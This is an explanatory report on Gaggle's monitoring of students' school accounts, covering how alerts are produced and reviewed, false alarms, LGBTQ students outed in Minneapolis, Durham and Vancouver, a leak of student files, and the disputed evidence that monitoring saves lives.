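# Gaggle's monitoring of student communications: false alarms, outed students and lawsuits

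## How Gaggle turns student writing into an alert

Gaggle, a US company, sells school districts software that scans what students write, send and receive in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying, drug use and sexual content. When the software flags something and a person at the company agrees that it looks worrying, Gaggle alerts the school. Jeff Patterson, still the chief executive, founded the company in 1998 to provide student email that schools could check for pornography and swearing. On its undated web page *Who we are*, Gaggle says it reaches more than 6 million students and has no venture-capital or private-equity backing.

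Outside writers give similar numbers. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP), counted roughly 1,500 districts and 6 million students. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), a law-school blog post from February, put the student figure at 5.8 million. Gaggle says it reviewed 9 billion pieces of content in the 2025–26 school year.

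### Why schools buy monitoring

The pandemic drove much of the demand for Gaggle. Nearly every child received a school laptop or tablet, and children without a computer at home began to use the school's for private conversation. By September 2021 the number of students Gaggle monitored had grown by more than 20%, according to an investigation by The 74, a nonprofit education news site, that MinnPost republished. Fear for students' lives grew over the same months. Gaggle (2021), in a letter to three US senators who had asked how its product worked, cited federal data showing that emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts among girls aged 12 to 17 were 50.6% higher in early 2021 than two years before. School shootings had already created a market for campus security.

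Liability is a less openly discussed motive. Patterson told Bryan and Lurye that if a student makes a threat on a school device, "the school's going to be held liable". In 2021, Gaggle gave new customers a template press release that credited the company with helping districts avoid tragedies "while also protecting their liability".

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) requires schools that take certain federal internet subsidies to block obscene material and monitor what minors do online. MOREnet, a Missouri network for schools and libraries, says on its sales page *Gaggle Safety Management* that the product's pornography detection helps with compliance, and Gaggle cites the Act when parents ask whether it invades their child's privacy. Cai argues that Congress meant to keep children away from harmful material and did not have constant surveillance of their behavior in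 mind. If so, CIPA is only a weak reason to scan a student's diary, though it is a fair reason to buy an image filter.

Price is also a factor in schools' use of Gaggle, which typically charged less than $6 per student per year in 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that schools turn to such products because they are easier to put in place than the counseling and health support that schools often cannot afford.

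Gaggle has bigger rivals. GoGuardian (2025) claimed to have 25 million students, about half of all schoolchildren in the country. *Securly Acquires Dyknow, To Combine Device Management and Monitoring Solutions* (Kuykendall, 2022) reported that Securly's monitoring covered more than 15,000 schools worldwide, with specialists analyzing what its AI detected. Bark and Lightspeed compete for the same customers, and Lightspeed has had private-equity backing, according to THE Journal's *Lightspeed Acquires Learning Analytics Provider CatchOn* (2022).

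The best survey of the industry is O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. They searched a database of government purchasing and an index of education technology, found 14 companies that monitor students online, and categorized what each company's website described. Twelve of the 14 reported monitoring around the clock, ten reported using AI to flag activity, and six reported a human review team. Only two offered crisis response by their own staff, including calls to police at the staff's discretion. The survey counted only what companies advertise, so it would miss reviewers that a company employs but doesn't mention. Still, human review sets Gaggle apart from much of the field, and the company emphasizes it heavily in its marketing.

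### From a document to a flag

Suppose a tenth-grader is at home at ten in the evening, writing a short story for English class in Google Docs. Near the end, the student writes, "I took my uncle's Glock out of the drawer. By morning I would end it all."

The district has authorized Gaggle to draw data from its accounts through a programming interface, a direct link between the two computer systems. The link works day and night and covers email, documents, chat and calendar entries in Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, along with the Canvas learning platform. Because the link is to the account, Gaggle also monitors what students do when they log in on a family computer. Gaggle cannot access students' private social media accounts, though Cai points out that it can see notifications from those services if a student signed up with a school email address.

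Gaggle told the senators in 2021 that it did not monitor web browsing. Two years later, Gaggle (2023) was advertising human review of worrying web searches to customers of iboss, a web-filtering company, and web activity is now part of its main product. In one answer in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, Gaggle still says it does not monitor web browsers, but in another it lists Safari, Edge and Chrome among the things it monitors.

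Software then has to find the story among billions of items. In 2021 it did so largely by matching text against a list of keywords. Records that The 74 obtained from Minneapolis show alerts set off by "cutting," "want to die," "end it all" and "Glock," so the invented story would have matched twice. The list also included "gay" and "lesbian." Keyword matching flags "cutting" in a recipe just as it does in a confession.

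Machine learning is meant to improve on keyword matching by weighing the words around a phrase. Gaggle was already using it in 2021 and described its method to the senators. Its reviewers label items as concerning or not relevant. Gaggle trains a model on about 45 million of these items and tests it on another 25 million. It produces a new version every four to eight weeks. Bryan and Lurye describe the current scanner as a machine-learning algorithm, and Patterson writes in Gaggle's *Founder Update* that its models learn from decades of reviewed incidents. Cai, writing this year, describes a proprietary list of blocked words, so Gaggle probably still uses keywords too.

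The labels used to train a model of this kind limit how well it can tell concerning writing from harmless writing. If reviewers have tended to mark violent fiction as concerning, the model will learn to flag it.

### What the reviewer decides

A human reviewer working for Gaggle receives the flagged passage as a screenshot. Gaggle and former contractors disagree about how much surrounding text comes with it. In *Meet the gatekeepers of students’ private lives*, an investigation for The 74 (Keierleber, 2022), a Gaggle spokeswoman said that contract reviewers see only "small snippets of text" and no identifying details. Former contractors recalled seeing long chat logs, nude photographs and sometimes names.

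The short story is most likely to lose its context at this stage. Without the title and the opening pages, two sentences in the first person read like a plan. The English teacher knows that the assignment was to write a thriller and that this student always kills off the narrator, but the reviewer doesn't. Gaggle removes names and backgrounds to protect privacy and prevent bias, which also removes much of what would show that the passage is harmless.

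If the first reviewer sees possible harm, a second reads the whole item, assigns it a category and judges its urgency. For web searches, the 2023 product sheet lists three choices: a curriculum-related search, which needs no action; questionable content, which is emailed to the school; and a possible student situation, which prompts an immediate phone call. An undated Gaggle sheet describes a milder tier for accounts, called a "violation." The student gets a warning by email, and administrators receive a copy after repeated warnings.

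If Gaggle sorted documents into the same three categories it uses for searches, the short story could plausibly fall into any of them. A reviewer who recognized it as fiction would dismiss it, one who was unsure would send an email, and one who mistook the narrator for the student would phone the principal to report that a child has a gun.

Email is by far the most common outcome. In the 2020–21 school year Gaggle made about 20,000 emergency calls and sent about 340,000 emails. The company's figures by category, with the share of alerts that went by phone worked out from them, are these:

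| Category | Phone calls | Emails | Share by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 8,715 | 133,998 | 6% |
| Violence toward others | 3,334 | 89,272 | 4% |
| Nudity and sexual content | 6,849 | 53,542 | 11% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 426 | 25,453 | 2% |
| Harassment | 39 | 25,816 | under 1% |
| Other | 722 | 12,315 | 6% |

Each district chooses who receives alerts, usually a principal, counselor or other administrator. Gaggle says that alerts about suicide and self-harm arrive within 17 minutes on average. Each alert links to the screenshot, which opens without a login for the first 72 hours so that someone woken at night can read it on a phone. This open access caused problems in Vancouver, Washington. Since January 2026, districts have also been able to hand alerts at night, on weekends and during school breaks to a service called AfterHours (Gaggle, 2026). The school decides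 how to respond. Staff may talk to the student, phone a parent or do nothing, as Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times explained in KNKX's radio interview *WA school districts monitoring thousands of students 24/7*.

Gaggle asks local police for a welfare check only if three attempts to reach the district's contacts fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger. The company says this happens in about 0.41% of incidents. At that rate, the roughly 360,000 alerts of 2020–21 would have led to nearly 1,500 police requests. Federal law requires Gaggle to report sexual images of children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The school learns that such an image exists but does not receive it.

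Gaggle can also quarantine an email or file so that the student or recipient cannot access it. In some districts email passes through the company's servers, so it can stop a message before delivery. Its letter to the senators says that explicit videos a Michigan man sent to an 11-year-old girl in New York State never reached her. The current product page, Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, advertises quarantine for explicit content, so the short story would not be quarantined. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, later sued partly over the quarantine of ordinary emails.

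### Who the reviewers are

Gaggle told the senators that a "highly trained content review team" assesses flagged items. It did not mention that the first reviewers were mostly contractors paid $10 an hour. Keierleber, who interviewed eight former reviewers, found that the company used about two dozen employees and as many as 600 month-to-month contractors at a time. None of the contractors interviewed had worked in school safety or mental health before. They said they applied online, got the job without an interview, and were trained with a slideshow and a quiz. The employees' training was longer, but one employee, Molly McElligott, said two weeks of it left new staff "more confused than when we started".

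Reviewers felt pressure to get through 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. That is very little time for a long conversation between two unhappy teenagers, though it is ample for a spam email. One former contractor said he was glad of the trivial items because they left him more time for the serious ones.

The company defended the arrangement more than it disputed the account. Its spokeswoman called the contractors "the very, very first pass" and said they needed no real training because they pass on any item they are unsure about. Patterson said some people decide too slowly for the job, and that using contractors keeps the service affordable for schools. A third party runs criminal background checks on the contractors. In its published account, Gaggle emphasizes its more senior staff. It cites supervisors with an average of five years at the company, instruction on implicit bias,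 and a team that includes social workers and therapists. It now advertises more than 30 full-time safety team members, all in the United States. *Who we are* gives no figure for contractors, so it is unclear whether the 2022 reporting still describes the first pass.

Several of the former reviewers still thought the work was worthwhile. McElligott once found a student's suicide note, and said that helping in that case "made me feel like the day was worth it".

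### False alarms and missed cases

This process can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert about content that poses no safety problem, and a missed case is a real sign of danger that the software does not report. The short story becomes a false alarm if the school is alerted to it. If a reviewer closes it instead, the school never knows, but the reviewer has still read a teenager's homework.

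Reducing missed dangers usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million items contain 100 real signs of danger. A strict setting might flag 60 of them along with 500 harmless items. To catch 90, the company has to loosen the setting so that vaguer language counts. Because harmless writing is so much more common, that might raise the number of harmless items flagged to 6,000. This tradeoff arises wherever the thing sought is rare and looks much like everything around it, and a better model reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

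Gaggle has chosen to flag too much rather than too little. Patterson told Keierleber that the algorithm errs on the side of caution because district leaders are "so concerned about students." As a result, reviewers saw essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird*, schoolwork about the Second World War and pictures of sunsets. One reviewer guessed that 99% of what reached him was mundane. Gaggle's *Unlocking Student Safety*, which argues against monitoring by AI alone, similarly reports that the company sends alerts for less than 3% of what the AI flags.

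Much therefore depends on the human reviewers, and the company's claims about this stage are harder to believe. Gaggle advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" but doesn't define the term on the product page. If it means that fewer than one alert in a hundred is a false alarm, it is hard to reconcile with the findings of Bryan and Lurye, who read alerts from Vancouver and judged many of them to be false alarms. The gap may arise partly because a company can count an alert as correct if an adult should have looked at it, while a student called in over a piece of fiction will count it as a mistake.

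Missed cases are even harder to measure, because an item that nobody reports leaves no alert to check. Both the software and the reviewers can cause them. McElligott recalled raising an exchange with clear plans for a sexual meeting, which she thought might involve trafficking or child abuse. She said her managers told her it was less serious than she believed.

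## Minneapolis and Durham: outed LGBTQ students and two districts that stopped

The 74 based its September 2021 investigation on nearly 1,300 incident reports that Gaggle had sent to the Minneapolis school district. The reporter, Mark Keierleber, had been looking into what changed in the city's schools after the district cut ties with the police over George Floyd's murder, according to the Online Journalism Awards' page on *The Spy Tech That Followed Kids Home*. The 74 filed public records requests and waited nearly a year for the documents, which covered the first six months of pandemic schooling.

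According to MinnPost, Jason Matlock, the district's security chief, received the first report a week after classes went online. Two more arrived within three minutes, and all three concerned children watching cartoon pornography. Sexual material eventually made up 38% of the reports, more than twice its share of Gaggle's national alerts in 2020–21. Suicide and self-harm made up 30%, and violence, including suspected child abuse, made up 18%. Profanity triggered about a fifth. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some reports fell into two categories.

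Some of the students' writing was clearly alarming. One student wrote "Kill me" in a document titled "goodbye." Other reports came from assignments in which students were supposed to discuss their feelings. Gaggle flagged "feel depressed" in a document called "SEL Journal" (SEL is social-emotional learning, which covers skills such as handling emotions) and "suicidal" in a "mental health problems workbook." A student who does such an assignment honestly may well write about family, illness and identity on the same page.

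Only about a quarter of the reports reached the district on a school day between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Gaggle told the US senators who questioned it that about two-thirds of alerts nationally fell between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Both figures may be right, because Gaggle's didn't separate weekdays from weekends, though the senators had asked for weekdays, and the six months in Minneapolis included the summer break. The summer break also means the Minneapolis figure probably overstates how much of the monitoring falls outside school time in a normal year.

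### How the district bought Gaggle and defended it

Minneapolis signed its first contract in March 2020, according to Axios's *Behind Minneapolis Public Schools' surveillance program*. It paid $99,603 for six months and skipped the normal purchasing rules. In September the school board's chair signed a three-year contract at $255,750 a year. Matlock said the usual process could have taken months and the district needed something immediately. He had been looking for an anonymous tip line, which Gaggle also sells, and ended up with the scanner as well. Students used the tip line three times in the six months that produced the 1,300 reports.

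Few students knew about Gaggle. In Best of SNO's *Gaggle MPS's new student surveillance software brings possible protection and danger*, a March 2021 article from South High School's student newspaper, Matlock said principals had asked to tell students school by school, without a district-wide announcement. South showed its students an explanatory video in February 2021, about eleven months after the first contract. The student representative on the school board learned of the contract from friends' text messages.

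The district defended Gaggle on the grounds that it found children in danger. Matlock described a middle-of-the-night alert about a suicide note. He phoned the parents, who knew their child was struggling but not how badly, and the district got the student help. "If it saved one kid," he told The 74, "I'll take it." Rochelle Cox, an associate superintendent, argued that students who knew about the monitoring could now ask for help indirectly, by writing where they knew the school would look. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law called that "ridiculous" and thought schools should tell students what help exists and make it comfortable to ask for.

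### Two ways an alert can out a student

An alert can out a student when a word such as "gay" triggers it. This can also happen when the software flags something else, usually talk of self-harm, in text that mentions that the writer is gay or transgender.

The evidence that keywords alone led to students being outed is limited. Best of SNO reported that staff at a Minneapolis school outed a student by calling the student's parents about an alert without first speaking to the student. The article mentions the case just after noting that "queer," "gay" and "lesbian" were on Gaggle's list, but it doesn't identify what triggered the alert. Privacy International's *School monitoring software places LGBTQ at risk*, a later retelling, states that LGBTQ keywords triggered it. Aesha Graffunder, the sophomore who described the case, objected to the phone call but thought that what the student wrote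 might have warranted a flag, which suggests the text contained more than an identity word.

Outing through a self-harm alert is easier to document. Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a transgender student in Minneapolis, wrote in a class assignment about a past suicide attempt and how music therapy had helped him cope. Gaggle alerted district security, and his parents learned of the assignment, which mentioned his gender identity, according to *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company* (Keierleber, 2022). His parents are affirming, so the disclosure did not put him at risk at home. He pointed out that the same alert could be dangerous for friends of his who were out at school but not to their parents.

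Gaggle said it had "gay" and "lesbian" on the list because LGBTQ young people are more likely than their peers to consider suicide, and because the words can reveal bullying. It told the senators that students in protected groups would benefit most from its product, and cited the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ youth, whose research found that they are four times as likely as their peers to attempt suicide.

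The suicide argument is weak. "Want to die" and "end it all" already set off alerts, so reviewers would have seen a gay student's use of those phrases anyway. Adding "gay" to the list flagged writing that mentioned being gay but contained none of the listed terms for distress. A few of those writers may have been in trouble and described it in words the list lacked, but a student's membership of a group with a higher suicide rate is little evidence that a particular essay is a cry for help. The bullying argument is better, since "gay" can be an insult in a message with no other listed word. Logsdon-Wallace still thought it was out of touch. He said classmates had called him almost every slur there is, but he said of "gay" and "lesbian" that "those words are not being used to bully people."

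It is hard to say how often monitoring outs students. The best-known figure comes from a 2022 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, in which nearly a third of LGBTQ students said that activity monitoring had outed them or someone they know. This isn't the rate at which students are outed, because many students can report the same case. If monitoring outs one student in a school of 600 and 199 others hear about it, a third of the school can truthfully say yes. The figure also covers monitoring software in general, not just Gaggle. It does suggest that many LGBTQ students have heard of a case, and that alone could make them guarded. In a 2021 CDT survey, 58% of students said they don't share their "true thoughts or ideas" because of monitoring, although most said they were comfortable with it.

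### From the Senate inquiry to the keyword list

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey wrote to Gaggle on September 29, 2021. They asked, among other things, whether the company tested its models for bias against LGBTQ students and tracked how often it flagged them. Gaggle answered that it could not track this because it had no data on students' race or sexual orientation. It said its safeguard was to anonymize what reviewers see. But a list of flagged words that includes "gay" will flag gay students more often even if no one knows their names, and Gaggle cannot find out how much more often without the data.

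Gaggle also said that in 12 years it had not received one complaint that its monitoring led to discrimination. The company may have received none, but the objections in Minneapolis had gone to the district, where Matlock acknowledged mistakes and said his office had asked colleagues to draft more guidance on sensitive topics.

In a report published in April 2022, Warren and Markey warned that monitoring could expose LGBTQ students to disproportionate discipline, wrongly flag their messages as threats, and increase students' contact with the police. *AI and a company help Cajon Valley surveil students*, an article on Gaggle's website, quotes them as saying their findings confirmed "the need for federal action."

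The Minneapolis district stopped using Gaggle on July 1, 2022, and told families at the bottom of a newsletter. Its spokesperson attributed the change to steep budget cuts that followed a new contract with educators, according to YR Media's *Minneapolis Schools To End Controversial Online Surveillance Tool* (2022). Minnesota lawmakers had just put strict limits on digital surveillance in schools, beginning with the 2022–23 school year. The law and two years of criticism may also have influenced the decision.

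The Trevor Project began listing Gaggle as a corporate partner in May 2022. It argued that monitoring would continue and that working with the industry would let it influence how companies treat LGBTQ students. Neither organization would say exactly what Gaggle had changed as a result. Keierleber reported the partnership on September 30. Within hours, as supporters threatened to stop giving, the charity announced that it would return Gaggle's $25,000. Gaggle said it was disappointed and took down its web page about the partnership.

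In *Trevor Project cuts ties with school surveillance vendor Gaggle after backlash*, Fight for the Future celebrated the decision and claimed that CDT had found Gaggle's software "routinely outs" LGBTQ students. CDT's survey figure can't support that claim, because it covers all monitoring, not just Gaggle's, and includes students who knew someone who had been outed.

In January 2023 Gaggle dropped the LGBTQ words from its list. It cited greater acceptance of queer students in schools, according to the report by The 74 that Stephen Downes quoted in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns*. That reason makes some sense for the bullying argument, because the words are a poorer sign of bullying if fewer students use them as insults. It doesn't address the suicide argument, which Gaggle had made to the senators fifteen months earlier.

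The change should have prevented most alerts triggered by an identity word alone, but perhaps not all. A model trained on years of flags on "gay" could still have partly associated the word with flagged content after Gaggle removed it from the list. Other listed words can also trigger flags on the same pages. EFF, which commended Gaggle for the removal, found in its own research that monitoring apps still commonly flagged LGBTQ resources for words like "sex" and "breasts."

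The new list made no difference for a student like Logsdon-Wallace. His assignment was about a suicide attempt, and a similar one would be just as likely to set off an alert in 2023 as in 2021, with the same sentences about gender in the alert. Gaggle could reduce the risk of outing students by sending schools only the passage about self-harm, but a counselor may need the omitted context. Otherwise, the risk depends on what staff do with the alert. In early 2021, Graffunder and Lee Lang, both sophomores at Roosevelt High School, had little objection to Gaggle itself but wanted a rule that staff talk to the student before calling home, except in an emergency. Matlock said there was no specific policy for handling alerts, and that staff responded as they would to the same problem in a school building.

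### Durham

In Durham, North Carolina, the parents were not affirming. The district had piloted Gaggle at six schools in 2021–22. *Student monitoring software draws scrutiny*, in The 9th Street Journal, reports that the company flagged 399 items that year and judged 27 of them to show an imminent threat. Staff could handle that load, about two alerts per school per week, and Bryan and Lurye report that most staff members surveyed found the software helpful.

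In February 2023, Anne Sutkowi-Hemstreet, the founder of a local group for LGBTQ families, told the school board about a student whom Gaggle had flagged during the pilot as at risk of self-harm. A school counselor shared the entire report with the student's parents, and it revealed that the student was LGBTQ. The parents did not support their child's identity and declined the mental health services the district offered. The account is secondhand but specific, and it doesn't suggest that the software malfunctioned, since the district paid Gaggle to flag students at risk of self-harm.

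Better training might have led the counselor to tell the parents only about the danger. But the district's rules required staff to release any Gaggle report to parents who asked for it, so parents who heard that an alert existed could still demand the full text.

By the time the board heard this, Gaggle was running in every Durham school. The district had switched it on for all grades on January 23, 2023, after four days of staff training, and told families by robocall three days later. In the first seven days Gaggle flagged 6,578 items, about 16 times the total for the whole pilot year, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing. Teachers noticed the volume, and one wrote to board member Natalie Beyer about seeing students' personal emails, photographs and recreational creative writing in that first week. The teacher said the training had given no direction on how to respond.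 Beyer read the letter aloud and compared the monitoring to "peeking in their diaries."

Glenn Thompson, then a senior at Durham School of the Arts, told the board that a teacher had promised to keep an assignment about mental health confidential. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private that a classmate had disclosed, and the classmate was "blindsided." According to Thompson, nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known about the monitoring. His school was not among the six in the original pilot, so this probably happened after the January expansion, which the board's chair also called a pilot.

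The board also heard evidence in Gaggle's favor at its February meeting. While members were discussing police welfare checks, two district staff members announced that an alert about a suicide letter had just come in. They had tried several times to reach the parents and then sent officers, who found the student safe at home.

Gaggle was to cost the district about $440,000 over two years, paid from a pandemic relief grant. One parent suggested that a few more social workers would be nice. Bettina Umstead, the board's chair, worried that the software would replace adults students could talk to. Neighboring Wake County had already ended its pilot.

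Durham's agreement was due to expire on June 30, 2023, and the board voted that year to stop using Gaggle. Bryan and Lurye report that the district decided the software was not worth the risk of outing students or eroding their relationships with adults.

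## Vancouver, Washington: exposed student files and the dispute over benefits

Gaggle featured Vancouver Public Schools, a district of roughly 22,000 students in southwest Washington, in its marketing. A Gaggle case study describes how the district extended monitoring from grades 3–12 to every grade, and in a Gaggle blog post a district official called the software "part of our basic infrastructure."

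Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times filed a public records request to find out what kinds of writing set off Gaggle alerts in Vancouver. The district sent her links to the screenshots behind the alerts without realizing that they needed no password. She and Sharon Lurye of the AP could open almost 3,500 student documents with the students' names visible. Bryan told KNKX that failing to redact the names broke federal student privacy law.

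Gaggle's design made the district's mistake much worse than it had to be. Anyone who had a link could open it, which let staff respond quickly at night, but the links kept working long after the emergency had passed. Many files had accumulated because Gaggle deletes ordinary material after 30 days but keeps flagged material until the student leaves, the district asks for a purge or the contract ends. In 2021 Gaggle had told the senators about its outside security audits, its penetration tests (attempts by hired testers to break in) and multi-factor login for its own staff. Those measures help keep intruders out, but they don't stop someone who receives a link from opening it.

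After learning what the reporters had received, Gaggle changed its system to require a login to view screenshots after 72 hours. The company said it had already been working on the change and had not yet rolled it out to every customer. The login requirement would have blocked access to most of the Vancouver files, since few of them could have been less than three days old when the district answered the request. During the first 72 hours, someone who is forwarded a link by mistake can still open it. Requiring a code texted to the emergency contact's phone would prevent most such access and take perhaps half a minute.

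### What the files contained

The students had used their school accounts to write about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders. The files also included poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. One student had threatened suicide in an email to someone who didn't return their love.

Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents in Vancouver for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Between October 2023 and October 2024, it issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of enrollment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics the share was about 1 in 4, perhaps because students there do more creative writing.

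The tenth of all students that Gaggle flagged isn't obviously too many, since federal figures cited by K-12 Dive show that nearly one in three teenage girls had seriously considered attempting suicide. The important question is whether Gaggle flagged the right students, and the evidence in the files is mixed. Bryan and Lurye judged many of the alerts serious and many others false alarms, including one about an essay on the importance of consent and one about a goofy chat between friends. Bryn Foster, a sophomore at the arts school, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being careful but thought it "can be a bit much."

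The screenshots potentially outed at least six students to school officials. One gay teenager had written in an online diary about struggling with homophobic parents. A call home is most dangerous for a student like this, and a Vancouver counselor told the reporters that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. If the screenshots date from the same year as the alert count, Gaggle had already removed LGBTQ words from its list, so something else in the students' writing probably triggered the alerts.

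Another student described anti-trans slurs and racist bullying in a Google survey form. The form's author had written, "I am not a mandated reporter, please tell me the whole truth." Mandated reporters are legally required to report suspected abuse. The form's author may have been sincere, but nobody can promise confidentiality on a monitored account.

The district apologized for releasing the documents and defended the monitoring. "I don't think we could ever put a price on protecting students," said Andy Meyer, the principal of Skyview High School. School officials argued that even alerts about minor issues are warranted. Chele Pierce, a counselor at Skyview, said a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise meet. Some students may well welcome that meeting, but on this view every alert counts as a success, so false alarms could never be evidence that the software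 was working badly.

The Vancouver school district appears to have kept Gaggle. Its latest contract, signed in summer 2024, covers three school years, and there seem to be no public reports that it ended the contract early or changed how staff handle alerts.

### The case that monitoring saves lives

The best argument for Gaggle is that it sometimes alerts adults to a child in danger when nobody else would have. The Vancouver counselor, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, receives three or four alerts a month. The counselor said families often don't know their child is struggling: "We open that door for that help."

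Gaggle's letter to the senators describes a more urgent case. One Friday evening Chris Taylor, the principal of Keene High School, received an alert about a student at risk of suicide while the district's student information system was down. Taylor rushed to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police to find the family's contact details on paper. They reached the student's mother, who found her daughter just as she was about to take an overdose. Gaggle chose this story because it makes the product look good, but a controlled trial isn't needed to believe that this alert helped.

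At Highline Public Schools, near Seattle, a middle school student who staff believed might be a trafficking victim described her situation on a monitored account, knowing that an adult would see it. Susan Enfield, then the superintendent, called it "that student's way of asking for help," and Bryan told KNKX that the student got help. Rochelle Cox had predicted this use in Minneapolis, and it evidently can work, at least for a student who knows about the monitoring. Highline has since stopped using Gaggle.

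The total number of such cases is much harder to establish. Gaggle said that it saved 1,408 lives in one year. Herold (2021), in *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*, reported that the company counted cases in which a district reported back that Gaggle had saved a student, the flagged content contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. In the letter to the senators, Gaggle attributed "at least 1,400" saved lives to its emergency phone calls, of which 8,715 concerned suicide and self-harm. That would mean about one in six of those 8,715 calls saved a life.

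The count is weaker where it relies on suicide plans. A definite plan is a very serious sign, but most people who make one don't go on to die by suicide, and some would have told a friend or a parent anyway. Gaggle told the senators that schools send back no information about specific students, so it also can't check what happened to the students it counted.

The total is hard to believe given the letter's own figure of over 6,000 suicides a year among Americans aged 12 to 24. Roughly 55 million people are that age, so the rate is about 11 per 100,000. At that rate, a group of 6 million, about the number of students Gaggle monitors today, would have around 650 suicides a year. Gaggle could have prevented 1,408 deaths only if its students would otherwise have died at more than twice that rate, and many of them are in elementary school, where suicide is very rare. Gaggle could still have prevented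 dozens of deaths, which would be a very good result for a few dollars per student, but nothing it has published shows the true number.

Rival companies make similar claims. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) reports that monitoring companies use internal data about their alerts to claim that they have saved thousands of lives.

### What RAND found

In December 2023, the nonprofit research organization RAND published an independent study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023). The researchers reviewed existing research and interviewed dozens of people, including school staff and parents. The study covers student monitoring software in general, including Gaggle. The researchers did not test any product, and they called their work a preliminary examination.

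The researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Opponents of monitoring tend to quote the part about benefits. School staff and health care providers described students at imminent risk whom the software had identified and the school's other programs would probably have missed. Interviewees also described harm. In a February 2024 essay for Time, the researchers recounted a teacher's story of a school that suspended a student in a mental health crisis instead of sending the student to a counselor. They also found that many schools automatically forward suicide alerts to the police on weekends and holidays. The evidence for the harms is of the same kind as the evidence for the rescues, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other.

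According to the essay, no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they really were at risk, or looked for at-risk students whom the software failed to flag. Without such studies, nobody can say how accurate the alerts are. Nobody had documented how schools and police responded or whether the students got care either, so even perfectly accurate alerts might do no good.

Evidence that students' writing contains usable warnings is somewhat better. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a 2021 study using data from Bark's school monitoring, found that warning signs online were associated with later suicide-related behavior. So there is probably something real for software to detect, but the association doesn't show that detecting it and phoning a principal leads to fewer deaths.

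### What counts of alerts can show

Owasso Public Schools, in Oklahoma, has used Gaggle since 2016. The district received close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. The US Department of Education later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, mostly in the form of homophobic bullying. When reporters asked why bullying remained a problem, the district's technology director, Russell Thornton, said that Gaggle was one tool and would not solve everything.

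Thornton is right that persistent bullying doesn't prove the software useless, since nobody knows how much there would have been without it. The federal finding is more telling than the number of alerts. Families had reported harassment directly to the district, and it failed to act properly on some of their reports. Better detection does little for a school that doesn't act on the information it already has. Owasso officials say they believe Gaggle has saved lives, but they don't track any measure of whether it works.

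In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office*. Florida's Baker Act allows authorities to order such an examination when a person appears to pose a danger to themselves or others.

The 72 involuntary examinations show that officials thought these students might be in danger, but not whether the officials were right or whether the examinations helped. The count therefore fits both a supporter's view that someone reached these children in time and a critic's view that the authorities detained them over something they typed. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that a high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The other 430 or so alerts were not necessarily false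 alarms, because a student can need help without meeting the legal standard for detention.

Comparing districts is also risky. Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students, so 500 alerts in four years is about one per 800 students per year. In Vancouver, about one student in ten was the subject of an alert in a single year. Differences in student behavior surely don't explain an 80-fold gap. Polk's figure probably covers only the most serious alerts, or the district uses very different settings. The one-in-seven share would be far smaller if the count included every email that Gaggle sends.

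### Counselors and silence

Vancouver's contract costs $328,036 for three school years. Bryan and Lurye point out that this is about the cost of employing one extra counselor. It is also about $5 per student per year, which is cheap for monitoring all 22,000 students in the district, something one more counselor could not do.

But people have to follow up on the alerts, and districts short of counselors, which have the strongest reason to buy the software, are the least able to do so. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, said that without enough counselors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention." Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Herold that schools should not monitor for self-harm unless they already have robust mental health resources.

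There is also better evidence for spending on care. *Effects of School-Based Mental Health Services on Youth Outcomes* (Golberstein, Zainullina and colleagues, 2023) used 19 years of data to compare schools that introduced mental health services with schools that had not. The services increased the use of outpatient care and reduced self-reported suicide attempts, but the study found no effect on average attendance or test scores. It evaluated full programs of services, not the addition of one counselor, so it doesn't settle how Vancouver should have spent its $328,036, but no study of comparable quality supports Gaggle.

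Monitoring may also lose value as students learn about it. The Vancouver counselor found Gaggle useful for spotting students at risk of self-harm, but said that students find ways around it once they learn it is flagging them. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Her father, Tim, had asked whether she could use her own laptop, but the district refused.

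Some of this silence is a safety problem as well as a privacy problem. Gaggle can't see a conversation about self-harm that a student moves to a private phone, and a student who stops looking for help loses something that might have protected them. The Highline student knew the same thing and responded in the opposite way. There is no good data on which response is more common among students in danger, and the answer could decide whether monitoring does more good than harm.

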